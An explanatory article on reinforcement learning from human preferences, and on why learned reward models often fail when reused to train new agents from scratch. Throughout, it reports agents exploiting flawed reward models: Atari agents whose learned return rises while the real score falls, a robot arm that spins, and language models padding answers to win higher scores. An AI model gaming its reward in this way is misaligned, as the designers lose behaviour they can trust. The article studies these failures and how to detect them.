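# The fragility of learned reward functions when retraining new policies

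## How a reward function is learned from preferences, and why it is reused

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as a simulated robot or a program that plays a video game, by trial and error. At each step the agent observes its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. Its return is the total reward it collects over an episode, which is one attempt at the task from start to finish. Training adjusts the policy to increase the return.

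For many tasks, nobody knows how to write a reward function. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. A programmer would have to define success in terms of the robot's sensor readings, and a rough definition often produces an agent that scores well without doing what its designers wanted. Most people can recognise when such a task has been done well, and the paper's method requires only that. People compare pairs of short recordings of the agent's behaviour, a neural network learns to predict their choices, and the agent trains on the network's output instead of a hand-written reward. The network is called the reward model, and the procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

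According to Nathan Lambert's RLHF Book, RLHF became widely known through ChatGPT. In ChatGPT, the policy is a language model and the behaviour is text. In games, robotics and text, researchers have mostly judged a reward model by the agent that trained alongside it. Many of them never checked whether the same reward model could train a different agent from scratch.

### The learning loop

The agent starts with an untrained policy and acts more or less at random. The system records the agent's behavior, cuts short segments out of the recordings and shows a person two at a time. In the experiments of Christiano and colleagues, the segments lasted one to two seconds, and most of the judges were contractors who had read a sentence or two about the task. A contractor picked the better segment, marked the two as equally good or declined to compare them. Each judgement, called a preference comparison,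 took three to five seconds. The researchers asked for comparisons instead of numerical scores because people found it much easier to be consistent that way.

The reward model then learns from all the comparisons so far. It takes in a single step, an observation and an action, and puts out a reward for that step; its estimate for a segment is the sum over the steps. Next the agent trains on these rewards with an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm. As its behaviour changes, new segments go to the judges, the reward model updates on the larger set, and the cycle starts again. (In the 2017 system all of this ran at once, and requests for comparisons thinned out as training went on.)

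The method needs little human attention. People judged less than 1% of the agent's experience. On a set of simulated robotics tasks, an agent trained with 700 comparisons performed nearly as well as one trained on the real reward, though results on seven Atari games with 5,500 comparisons were more mixed. With 900 comparisons, in under an hour, the researchers taught a simulated hopping robot to do backflips, a task for which they had no reward function.

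Repeating the cycle is important. When Christiano and colleagues gathered all the comparisons at the beginning of training, the agents did poorly. On Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, so the rallies went on forever. They attribute this to the agent moving on to situations that the early comparisons did not represent, which leaves the reward model capturing only part of the true reward. In the full loop, new comparisons keep correcting the reward model until the loop ends.

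### From comparisons to numbers

The link between a person's choice and the reward model's numbers is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a method for ranking things by paired comparison. If the rewards in one segment sum to a and those in the other sum to b, the predicted probability that a person prefers the segment with sum a is

exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b))

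which is the same as 1 / (1 + exp(b − a)), so that only the difference between the sums counts. Suppose they are 3 and 1. Then exp(3) is about 20.1 and exp(1) about 2.7, and 20.1 divided by 22.8 gives a probability of about 0.88. Equal sums give 0.5. Chess players will recognise the idea from Elo ratings, where the gap between two ratings predicts who wins.

Training adjusts the network to make people's actual choices as probable as possible. It does this by minimising the cross-entropy loss, which for a clear choice is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gave that choice. If the judge picks the segment with sum 3, the loss is about 0.13. If the judge picks the other, the loss is about 2.13, and the update narrows the gap between the sums. Christiano and colleagues also allowed for mistakes by assuming a 10% chance that a person answers at random, which lowers the predicted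 probability in this example from 0.88 to 0.84. They usually fitted three networks, each on a resampled set of comparisons, then normalised and averaged the outputs. Such a group is called a reward ensemble.

Each judgement covers a whole segment without identifying which step earned the preference, so the network has to infer this from many comparisons. The reward model's accuracy on the comparisons and the agent's return also measure different things, so a good fit does not guarantee a good agent. In a demonstration run in *Learning a Reward Function using Preference Comparisons*, a tutorial for the open-source library imitation, the reward model for a pendulum task reaches 96% accuracy on its latest pass over 200 training comparisons, while the agent's return under the real reward rises only from about −1,320 to −1,260. The run lasts 5,000 steps, which is far too short to train a good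 agent; the tutorial recommends a million.

### What comparisons leave open

If the two segments with sums of 3 and 1 each have 25 steps, adding 0.2 to the reward at every step raises the sums to 8 and 6. The difference is still 2, so the probability is still 0.88. Comparisons between equally long segments therefore cannot be used to distinguish the old reward function from the new one, however many are collected. If the segment with sum 1 had only 10 steps, the sums would become 8 and 3, and the probability would rise above 0.99. Reward models for language models have the same limitation because, as the RLHF Book explains, the training loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two completions.

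The constant usually makes no difference to the agent either. If every episode has the same number of steps, the constant changes every policy's return by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. Christiano and colleagues shifted the rewards to average zero. But if episodes can end early, a positive constant rewards the agent for prolonging the episode, and a negative one rewards it for finishing fast. According to the documentation of the imitation library, reward learning can succeed in two common test tasks, MountainCar and CartPole, by getting only the sign of the reward right. The library therefore blocks preference learning on tasks of this kind by default, and Christiano and colleagues had removed variable-length episodes from their experiments for much the same reason.

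Doubling every reward in the example raises the probability of choosing the better segment from 0.88 to 0.98, so how often people pick the worse segment gives evidence of the reward's scale. A judge who never errs provides no such evidence, because doubling the rewards does not change which sum is larger. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, treated the scale as arbitrary and reset it every 100,000 steps.

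*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows how much ambiguity in the reward would remain with unlimited data. If people compare all possible segments, of any length, and err exactly as the Bradley-Terry formula predicts, their comparisons determine the reward of every transition that can occur (a transition is a move from one state to another by way of an action). The comparisons also determine the additive constant, because people can compare a one-step segment with an empty one, whose total reward is zero by definition.

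If people compare only whole episodes, the reward is somewhat less determined. Transitions that the agent can never reach from a starting state may then have any reward. The comparisons also cannot reveal potential shaping, which assigns a number Φ to each state and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where γ is the discount on future reward. Over an episode, the added terms cancel except for the starting state's Φ, so if all starting states have the same Φ, every return shifts by the same amount. Potential shaping never changes which policies are best.

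Judges who never err convey less than judges who sometimes do, because their comparisons reveal only how episodes rank. Episodes with returns of 0, 1 and 3 rank the same way as episodes with returns of 0, 2 and 3. But an even gamble between the worst and best episodes is worth 1.5, which is better than a certain 1 and worse than a certain 2, so when outcomes depend on chance, the ranking alone may not determine what the agent should do. Apart from this case, Skalse and colleagues find that the remaining ambiguity is harmless for anyone who wants an optimal policy in the same environment. If a reward model still fails to train a new agent there, the cause is probably one of the theorems' idealised assumptions, especially unlimited data.

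A real data set holds a few hundred or a few thousand comparisons, all from places where the agent happened to go. These comparisons directly constrain the reward only for the situations they contain. If the agent never entered the east wing of a building, no comparison includes it, so the training loss is the same whatever reward the network assigns there. The network still assigns a reward by extrapolating from the rooms it has data on, and two networks that fit the comparisons equally well can assign completely different rewards to the east wing.

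*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, a 2025 conference paper, shows mathematically that a reward model can have a low error on its data distribution and still produce a policy with large regret, which means a return far below the best achievable. This happens mainly because optimising the policy shifts the agent away from that distribution. A low enough expected error on test data does guarantee low regret, but in practice it is hard to know how low the error must be.

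### The sampler and the relearner

The sampler is the agent that trains while the reward model is still learning, and its behaviour supplies the comparisons. A relearner is a new agent that starts from a randomly initialised policy and trains on the frozen reward model, which receives no new comparisons. To judge either agent, an experimenter needs the ground-truth reward, which defines the intended task and is known to the experimenter but never shown to the agents. A relearning failure occurs when the sampler does well but a relearner trained on the same reward model earns a low ground-truth return.

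There are reasons to train a relearner even when the sampler's policy can already do the task. One is that algorithms improve. Christiano and colleagues chose policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly, partly because these cope well with a reward that keeps changing during training. Freezing the reward model removes that constraint, so a researcher can switch to whatever algorithm is strongest. Someone may also want to train a larger policy network from scratch, or a smaller one for cheaper hardware.

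Reusing a reward in a new environment is more ambitious, as when a reward learned in a simulator is used to train a policy on a physical robot. Skalse and colleagues point out that no guarantee is possible if the two environments let the agent reach very different states, because the reward in the new states depends mostly on how the network extrapolates. They also prove that even small differences in dynamics can leave a reward learned from expert demonstrations essentially arbitrary wherever the dynamics differ. The theorem does not apply to ideal comparisons of segments, which determine the reward of every possible transition, but it suggests that even a small change of environment may matter.

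Reusing a reward model also avoids the cost of new labels, provided the model works for the next policy. This was a weak reason for reuse in 2017, when Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons took roughly five hours and cost $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for a day of computing. It is a stronger reason for language models, whose training often costs millions of dollars in data and computing, according to the RLHF Book.

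In the imitation tutorial, reuse is the natural last step. After the loop ends, the user wraps the environment in the learned reward, trains a new agent on that reward alone, and scores it on the original reward. Lev McKinney, Yawen Duan, David Krueger and Adam Gleave examined how often this step can be trusted in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*. They presented the paper at two workshops of the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2022, one on deep reinforcement learning and one on machine-learning safety, and posted a longer version in January 2023. They claim that a reward model can look sound when researchers test only the policy trained alongside it, yet fail to train a new policy from scratch, which would mean it has not captured the intended behaviour. The severity of the failure can depend on the design of the reward model and the mix of behaviour in the data, so they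 call for more evaluations that train new policies. Ibarz and colleagues had seen the same failure in some Atari games in 2018, but no paper had focused on its causes.

In these experiments, a program generated the comparisons from the ground-truth reward, without human judgments. imitation's *Preference Comparisons* lists such synthetic comparisons as the default and so far the only option in the library, which McKinney and colleagues used. Synthetic labels make many repeated runs practical and rule out human error and disagreement as causes of failure. People may judge differently, but in the Atari experiments of Ibarz and colleagues, human comparisons gave clearly worse results than synthetic ones in three of nine games and better results in only one. Human labels would therefore probably not have fixed a reward model that breaks with synthetic ones.

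## How to test whether a learned reward function can train a new agent

The most direct test is to train new agents on the reward model and see how they do. A careful version has five steps:

1. Finish reward learning and freeze the reward model.
2. Fix the normalisation, meaning any rescaling of the reward model's inputs and outputs.
3. Train several new agents on the frozen reward model, each from its own random starting policy.
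4. Score these relearners on the ground-truth reward.
5. Compare their returns with the sampler's, and with the return of a control agent that trains on the ground-truth reward.

Normalisation is easy to overlook. Multiplying every reward by ten leaves the best policy unchanged, but a learning rate that suits one scale may not suit the other. Ibarz and colleagues say deep reinforcement learning is very sensitive to reward scale, and chose a standard deviation of 0.05 by trial and error. McKinney and colleagues normalised the learned reward to mean zero and standard deviation one during reward learning, and in their gridworlds they froze those statistics for retraining. An output normaliser that keeps updating does limited harm, because it changes only the scale and offset of the reward. Input normalisation is riskier, because if the running averages keep moving as the relearner explores,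 the same observation earns a different reward, and the experimenter is no longer testing the reward model that reward learning produced.

### Repetitions and controls

For each setting of their main experiment, McKinney and colleagues repeated reward learning ten times and trained five relearners on each reward model. Comparing the five relearners shows how much results depend on luck in policy training. Judging whether the method reliably produces usable reward models requires comparing the ten repetitions, because each one collects different comparisons from a different sampler. The 50 relearners are therefore closer to ten independent results than to 50. The same limit applies to a different kind of test in a robotics paper, *Event2Reward* (2026), which reports a reward model's accuracy as 95.0%, with an interval from 89.9% to 99.0%, and notes that the interval leaves out the variation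 from training the reward model again.

Their relearners used the sampler's algorithm and settings, which leaves fewer possible explanations for a failure. Testing with a different algorithm is closer to how people will want to reuse the reward model, but scores can differ enormously between algorithms even when no reward model is reused. Ibarz and colleagues compared their agent, which estimates the value of each action, with the policy-gradient agent of Christiano and colleagues. Each agent had trained alongside its own reward model, with broadly similar numbers of comparisons. On the racing game Enduro, the first agent scored 1,600 and the second scored 0, while on Beamrider the first scored 3,000 and the second scored 10,000. Anyone who plans to switch algorithms should probably test the old one first and then the new one.

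The control agent shows what the algorithm can achieve with a correct reward. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) trained agents on the Atari game Seaquest, using a reward model that had learned with the game's score visible on the screen. The agents scored 712 with the score visible and 540 with it hidden. Agents trained on the true reward also fell, from 1,746 to 934, so the drop alone doesn't show that hiding the score damaged the reward model. Relative to the control, the learned reward did better with the score hidden (58%, against 41%). In a small enough gridworld, the experimenter can avoid depending on how well the algorithm trains the agent by calculating the best policy for the learned reward directly, much as McKinney and colleagues did.

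### Frozen reward models on Atari

Ibarz and colleagues ran an early version of the test in 2018. Their agents learned nine Atari games from expert demonstrations and up to 6,800 preference comparisons. For each game, the researchers then froze the reward model from the best run and used it to train a new agent from scratch for 50 million steps.

The new agent did not do significantly better in any game than agents that had trained while the reward model was still learning, even though a finished reward model should make learning easier by giving good guidance from the first step. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, it did much worse. The researchers had chosen the best run, so bad luck in reward learning cannot explain this. But they used only one reward model per game, so the experiment gives little evidence of how often such failures happen.

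For the three failures, they plotted two curves over training: the game score and the learned return, which is the total reward the reward model assigns to an episode. The learned return rose while the score fell sharply. This pattern means the agent is exploiting the reward model, by behaving in ways that the model scores highly and the game does not. The researchers partly blame imprecise timing, since a reward model can be accurate over a long stretch of play and still assign rewards at slightly the wrong moments, which an agent can learn to exploit. Checking the reward model on the successful sampler's own play had given little warning of the failures. In Montezuma's Revenge, the reward model trained on synthetic comparisons had matched the true reward reasonably well on that play.

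A learned return that stays flat is harder to interpret. Either the reward model gives poor guidance to an agent that starts from random behaviour, or the optimiser has failed. It helps to score the control agent's episodes with the reward model and compare the two agents' learned returns. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) did this for several simulated robots in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. On Reacher, in which an arm must touch a target, the new agent had a learned return of 45.0 and the control only 3.4, although the control did far better on the true reward (−5.6, against −42.7). This showed that the optimiser had worked but the learned reward was wrong. On the running robot HalfCheetah, with their largest data set, the new agent had a learned return of 191 and the control 816. Training had failed to find a policy that scored as well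 as the control's under the reward model, so they blame the optimiser and expect more careful tuning to help.

This comparison cannot rule out a reward that ranks finished policies correctly but is very hard to learn from. Researchers can check for this by starting another agent from the sampler's policy. If that agent keeps its high return while agents that start from random policies make little progress, the reward model works near good behaviour, but new agents have trouble reaching that behaviour.

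### Is a successful sampler enough?

Ibarz and colleagues concluded from their failures that feedback should continue, not that the reward models were useless. During online training, the score sometimes dropped while the learned return rose, but the exploitation persisted only when they froze the reward model. While feedback continues, people can mark an exploit as bad once it appears often enough in the agent's behaviour.

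McKinney and colleagues accept that someone who needs only one passable policy for the exact training environment can keep the sampler and discard the reward model. But they argue that such a method has not learned a reward function. At most, it learns a policy from preferences, using the reward model to help guide training.

The two papers' experiments do not conflict. Their implications depend on whether the goal is a good policy or a reward function that generalises. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) makes the same distinction for reward functions written by language models, treating performance with other random seeds as irrelevant to the first goal and as all that matters for the second. Continued feedback is sound advice for obtaining a good policy, but it gives up much of the benefit of a reward function that generalises, because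 every new agent then needs its own judges and comparisons.

A successful relearner does not prove that the reward is right. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a user who likes outcome A best, then B, then C. A reward function that ranks them A, C, B still sends every agent to A. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the worst of the three. Retraining in the original environment cannot detect this error. Successful retraining does show that the reward model can train agents in that environment with that algorithm, which is what someone planning to reuse it that way needs to know.

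### Cheaper checks

Each relearner requires a full training run. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022) also note in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* that running experimental policies is often infeasible in areas such as driving and health care. Several checks don't require training a new agent.

**Held-out preference accuracy** is the share of comparisons, kept back from training, on which the reward model scores the better segment higher. It costs almost nothing. It also measures the reward model only on behaviour like the behaviour in the data, and a new agent may go elsewhere. Tien and colleagues trained reward models on 52,326 comparisons and got these results:

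| Task | Held-out accuracy | Success, agent trained on learned reward | Success, control agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The Reacher agent folded its arm and spun. In the feeding task, nearly all the data showed the spoon approaching from the front, and the learned reward kept rising as the spoon moved past the mouth and behind the patient's head.

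However, *RoboReward* (2026), which tests general-purpose reward models for robots, found a strong positive correlation between a reward model's accuracy on held-out recordings and the performance of policies trained with it. Both findings can be true. Accuracy may well separate good reward models from bad ones when the candidates differ a lot, so low accuracy is a good reason to reject a model. But high accuracy is only weak evidence that a particular model is safe to train on.

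**EPIC distance** (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) compares two reward functions directly, usually the learned one and the ground truth. Gleave and colleagues designed it to ignore differences that leave the best policy unchanged: the scale, an added constant and potential shaping. The calculation has four steps:

1. Choose a coverage distribution, which is the set of transitions on which to compare the rewards.
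2. Remove any shaping by replacing R(s, a, s′), the reward for moving from s to s′ by action a, with R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]. Here E is an average over randomly drawn states S and S′ and actions A, and γ is the discount. If shaping has added γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward, the extra terms cancel.
3. Compute the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over the coverage distribution.
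4. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2).

The result is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated rewards and 1 for exact opposites. Gleave and colleagues tested it in a maze where the agent must go around a wall to reach a goal. Two of their reward functions came from adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which learns from expert demonstrations and, like the preference loop, trains an agent alongside the reward.

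| Reward function | EPIC distance, random agent's transitions | EPIC distance, random and expert transitions mixed | True return, agent trained alongside | True return, new agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | 0.00 | 0.00 | – | −5.19 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.07 | 0.06 | – | −5.57 |
| AIRL, states only | 0.57 | 0.40 | −5.43 | −27.3 |
| AIRL, states and actions | 0.78 | 0.89 | −5.05 | −30.7 |
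| "Mirage" | 0.02 | 0.40 | – | −30.4 |

Both AIRL rewards would have passed a test that evaluated only the agent trained alongside them, but new agents trained on them failed badly. EPIC correctly indicated the problem without any retraining.

The last row shows a flaw that EPIC can miss. The researchers designed the Mirage reward to produce this failure. It is correct everywhere except near one out-of-the-way spot, where it is higher than at the goal. A random agent hardly ever gets there, so the EPIC distance on its transitions is tiny. Tien and colleagues found the same problem with real reward models. On the transitions used for reward learning, a larger network was slightly closer to the true reward than a smaller one (a distance of 0.21, against 0.23). On the transitions that new agents visited, it was further away (0.71, against 0.60). The most informative coverage distribution therefore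 comes from training a new agent, which EPIC was meant to make unnecessary.

Step 2 also causes problems because it pairs states at random. The reward model then has to score impossible moves, such as a household robot teleporting across a room, and those scores are close to arbitrary. Wulfe and colleagues propose a variant, DARD, that draws the next state from a model of the environment's dynamics.

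Researchers also disagree about what a small EPIC distance guarantees. Gleave and colleagues prove that it limits the regret of the best policy for the learned reward, provided the coverage distribution includes the transitions that matter. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) object in *STARC* that EPIC does not limit regret as a share of the gap between the best and worst possible returns, which is usually what people care about. Across 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments, regret had a correlation of 0.778 with EPIC and 0.856 with their own distance. EPIC can also raise false alarms. In one of McKinney and colleagues' gridworlds, the distance grew while the relearners did as well as before.

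**Saliency maps** show which parts of the input affect the reward model's output most. The simplest kind shows how much the output would change with a small change to each pixel. Michaud and colleagues used one on a gridworld where the agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching a goal block in one of two corners. The map suggested that the reward model ignored the picture from before the move, which it needed to know where the goal was. They guessed that it had learned to output 1 whenever no goal block was visible, since an agent standing on the goal covers it up. They confirmed this by deleting the goal from hand-made test pictures, for which the reward model's output was close to 1.

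When Michaud and colleagues put goals in both corners at once, the reward model's outputs were badly distorted, but new agents trained on it did almost exactly as well as agents trained on the true reward, because reaching a goal still earned slightly more reward than anything else. The same reward model would have failed completely if an object had deleted the goals. Saliency maps can expose a strange rule in a reward model, but they cannot show whether the rule will matter to a policy, and Michaud and colleagues warn that a map that shows no problems may give false security. *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (Jenner and Gleave, 2022) offers a partial remedy, which is to convert the reward into a simpler one with the same best policies before plotting it.

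### When there is no ground-truth reward

Outside benchmarks, there is usually no ground-truth reward for scoring relearners or computing EPIC. The retraining test still works if people do the scoring. An experimenter can train the relearners as before, then show judges pairs of episodes, one from a relearner and one from the sampler, and ask which is better. The sampler's episodes also replace the control in the diagnosis. If the relearner gets a higher return under the learned reward but people prefer the sampler, the relearner is exploiting the reward model.

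The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, from *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025), measures how closely a reward function's rankings of episodes agree with people's. Without ties, it is the number of pairs on which they agree minus the number on which they disagree, divided by the total, so agreement on 90 pairs out of 100 gives 0.8. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) uses the coefficient instead of retraining because training policies in its environments takes too many resources, and it states that its aim is aligned reward functions, not ones that can train policies. The score depends heavily on which episodes are ranked. The Reacher reward that taught an arm to spin would score about 0.93 on its own test comparisons. The ranking therefore needs to include episodes from relearners, or at least from agents that behave very differently from the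 sampler.

If training even one relearner would take too much compute, Gleave and colleagues suggest training several reward models with different methods or data and measuring the EPIC distances between them. A large cluster of similar reward models is more likely to be right, since different methods or data led to similar results. This agreement is weaker evidence when all the models learned from the same sampler's behaviour, because they may all be wrong about states the sampler rarely visited. Wide disagreement is more informative, because at most one of the clusters can be right.

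## What makes a learned reward function fail with a new agent

Reward models that agree on the states the sampler visited can disagree everywhere else, so the sampler's behaviour is an obvious possible cause of relearning failures. McKinney and colleagues varied how long the sampler trained, first with a simulated robot and then in a small gridworld. In a larger gridworld, they kept the sampler's training the same and varied the reward model.

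### More sampler training, worse relearners

HalfCheetah is a two-legged robot that has to run forwards. Its ground-truth reward is its forward speed minus a penalty for forceful actions. Every run of reward learning used 2,000 comparisons between 50-step segments, spread over 50 rounds. Only the sampler budget varied, which is the total number of environment steps the sampler trains for during reward learning. The sampler trained for 20,000 steps per round with the smallest budget, 1 million steps, and 160,000 with the largest, 8 million. Each budget had ten reward models and 50 relearners.

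Samplers with larger budgets earned higher returns, as expected, but relearners earned lower ground-truth returns when the sampler's budget had been larger. Ranking these reward models by sampler return would therefore roughly reverse their ranking by relearner return.

The extra steps added no comparisons, so the harm almost certainly came from what the comparisons contained. McKinney and colleagues plotted the true reward of the compared segments for an example run at each extreme. In the 8-million-step run, the segments were concentrated at high rewards, presumably because the sampler had become good early on. In the 1-million-step run, they were spread much more evenly from low to high. The researchers hypothesise that a reward model trained mostly on good behaviour overfits to it and guides a new agent poorly. A new agent starts by moving at random, and few of the comparisons show which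 clumsy movements are a step towards running.

This coverage hypothesis is plausible, but they did not test it by changing the data alone. A sampler that trains for longer may also settle on one way of running, and its data would then lack variety as well as bad behaviour. A cleaner experiment would replace some of the 2,000 comparisons from an 8-million-step run with comparisons between poor segments, then retrain.

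In the small gridworld, by contrast, larger budgets did not significantly harm the relearners. The grid has 10 × 10 cells, and the agent starts in the lower left corner and earns a reward of 10 for reaching the lower right. Returns for both samplers and relearners rose with the budget at first, then levelled off with the relearners slightly ahead. But the learned rewards did get worse by another measure, as their EPIC distance from the true reward began to rise after 400,000 steps.

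McKinney and colleagues suggest that in such a simple task, either the sampler finds the best policy for the current learned reward in every round, so a relearner can only match it, or the sampler explores too little and reward learning fails completely. Another reason not to read much into the result is that the researchers calculated the gridworld relearners' policies directly. These relearners never went through an early stage of training in which they needed guidance, so the problem the researchers suspect in HalfCheetah could not have appeared. The gridworld does show that a larger sampler budget is not always harmful.

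### Spurious high rewards

The larger gridworld has 20 × 20 cells. A wall with a gap two cells wide separates an inside half from an outside half, and the agent earns reward for staying inside. True rewards range from −1 to 10. The sampler trained for 500,000 steps with 2,500 comparisons. It typically stayed inside, so the comparisons often contained too little information about the outside half.

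McKinney and colleagues repeated this with 20 random seeds. With a single reward model, some relearners did much better than their samplers, but almost as many did much worse, some with returns near zero. With an ensemble of five reward networks, every relearner did at least as well as its sampler. The ensemble made very little difference to the samplers, so testing only them would not have shown its benefit.

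The researchers again solved for the relearners' policies directly, so the bad results came from errors in the learned reward, not from a failed optimiser. The single networks gave some outside cells a higher reward than any cell the sampler had visited. The paper calls these spurious high rewards "reward delusions". A policy that maximises the learned reward goes through the gap to collect them, whereas the sampler could do well without ever encountering them.

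An example with invented numbers shows how easily this can happen. Suppose the comparisons contain nothing about 200 outside cells, and the network's rewards for those cells are independent random errors with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 5. The highest of the 200 errors is, on average, about 2.75 standard deviations above the mean, or 13.7. The true best reward is only 10, so the best policy for the learned reward would usually be to leave. If five networks make independent errors, averaging their rewards divides the standard deviation by √5, to about 2.2, and the expected maximum falls to about 6.1. The chance that at least one cell exceeds 10 drops from 99% to less than 0.1%.

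In the actual experiment, many relearners did well with a single network, so the real errors must have been smaller than these or less independent from cell to cell.

### Why real ensembles gain less

Five networks with the same architecture, trained on overlapping data, will make some of the same mistakes, and averaging does nothing to remove a mistake that they all share. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, use a standard formula to describe this. If J models have errors with standard deviation σ and the average correlation between their errors is ρ, the variance of the averaged error is

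σ² (1/J + (J − 1)ρ/J)

With no correlation, this is σ²/J, as in the example above. With a correlation of 0.5, most of the benefit disappears:

| Reward models averaged | Correlation between errors | Standard deviation of the average | Expected highest error in 200 cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 5.0 | 13.7 |
| 5 | 0 | 2.2 | 6.1 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 3.9 | 10.6 |
| Unlimited | 0.5 | 3.5 | 9.7 |

Five models are no longer enough to bring the expected maximum below 10, and even an unlimited number would barely do it.

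The two-room gridworld was probably an unusually favourable case. Each cell has its own input to the network, so the input weights for a cell that never appears in the data stay at their random starting values. Those values differ between networks, and so do many of the resulting errors. Robot sensor readings and text don't have a separate input for each situation, and networks that have learned the same pattern from the data tend to extrapolate it in the same direction.

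Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found this with language models. They trained 25 reward models of each size on the same preferences, starting from five base models that differed only in the random seed for their initial training on general text. The 25 were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons, but they disagreed much more once a policy had trained on one of them, especially if they came from different base models. They then used reward models to pick the best of many candidate summaries. A larger reward model scored the chosen summary higher than the original policy's 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble built on one base model, and 90% with an ensemble built on five.

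Ensembles of reward functions helped, and more diverse ensembles helped more, but some failures affected every member. After training against an ensemble for helpfulness, a language model wrote about half its answers as lists, compared with roughly 8% in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length. All the members scored lists and long summaries highly, so averaging the scores could not discourage either habit.

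More recent results point the same way. Afrin and Shihab estimate that four real reward models were worth only about 1.5 independent ones, which corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.56. The true figure may be lower, because they measured errors against another learned model, and that model's own mistakes look like errors shared by all four. In a test on school maths problems, averaging five models raised the share of correct answers selected by 2.8 percentage points over a single model, and no more elaborate way of combining them clearly beat the plain average. (The model writing the answers was very small and solved only 3% of the problems, so the gain could be quite different elsewhere.)

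Building an ensemble from different developers' models does not solve the problem either. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a language model trained on the average verdict of itself and three frozen models from other families. Its accuracy on maths problems rose at first, but with longer training it fell while the ensemble's reward kept rising.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) explains mathematically why ensembles help. If a reward model is close to the true reward on the starting model's outputs, the gains from training on it carry over to the true reward, and averaging reward models from different training runs can bring the learned reward closer. Ensembles can still fail because averaging removes only the errors that vary from run to run.

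Disagreement within an ensemble is not a reliable warning either. Afrin and Shihab prove that the members' scores alone cannot reveal an error they all share. If every reward model overrates long summaries by the same amount, their scores are the same as they would be if long summaries were better. Detecting the error requires outside evidence, such as human judgements or a relearner's return under the ground-truth reward.

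### Broader data

If missing data causes the failures, the natural remedy is to collect comparisons over a wider range of behaviour, though Tien and colleagues showed in 2022 that a wide range of quality is not sufficient. They made their recordings by adding different amounts of noise to an expert policy, so the data ran from good behaviour to bad, a spread that the 8-million-step HalfCheetah data lacked. Their reward models still failed to train good policies, despite high accuracy on held-out comparisons.

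One cause is reward misidentification, in which the reward model relies on something that correlates with the true reward in the data but does not determine it. In the robot-arm task Reacher, the true reward does not depend on joint speed. But states with high speeds happened to have slightly higher rewards in the data, so the reward model learned to give higher rewards for speed, and the new agent spun its arm. When researchers removed irrelevant inputs such as joint speeds, the agents did much better, and performance in Reacher fell almost linearly as more of these inputs were added back.

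Removing inputs is not a general solution. In the feeding task, the misleading quantity was the spoon's position relative to the mouth, which the reward model needs. Hiding relevant information can also make the new agent fail. When the reward model could not observe the food, the new agent brought the spoon to the patient's mouth but spilled the food, and succeeded only 4% of the time. An agent trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without observing the food either, so observing it was necessary only for learning the reward. Tien and colleagues also tried penalising the agent for moving away from the training data, but performance got even worse.

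The data must include examples that separate the true cause of the reward from whatever happens to accompany it. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) studies this problem in gridworlds. In some, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples while the agent moves and calms when it stops. If the recorded agents go straight to the goal and stop there, calm water predicts success, and a reward model may learn to reward calm water anywhere. The paper's method picks the recording whose rank would most reduce the reward model's uncertainty, then asks for enough comparisons to place it in a full ranking. In a task with lava to avoid, agents trained on the resulting rewards had an average return of 17.7, against 8.7 for standard preference learning with the same number of comparisons. The evidence is weak, with only five seeds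 per task and p-values of up to 0.1. Two other methods of choosing comparisons by uncertainty were often no better than the standard one, so not every measure of uncertainty reliably helps.

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, offer more encouraging evidence. Their method starts with a flawed hand-written reward and learns a correction from comparisons between the behaviour of the current policy and that of a fixed reference policy. The reference policy would normally be a reasonable one, but a randomly initialised policy worked about as well. They conclude that the reference policy's coverage matters, not its performance. This fits the coverage hypothesis, since a random policy supplies the sort of behaviour a new agent will show early in training.

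The researchers also ran the retraining test, citing McKinney and colleagues as the reason. New policies trained on the repaired rewards were near-optimal in simulations of traffic control, pandemic policy and insulin dosing. In the insulin task, however, performance deteriorated when training ran much longer than it had during the repair, so they recommend training a new policy for the same number of steps as in the repair. The hand-written reward probably contributed to these results. When the researchers replaced it with a random neural network in a gridworld, the method did not recover near-optimal performance. One baseline, which learned a reward ensemble from scratch, fluctuated or declined in performance in several tasks as it received more comparisons.

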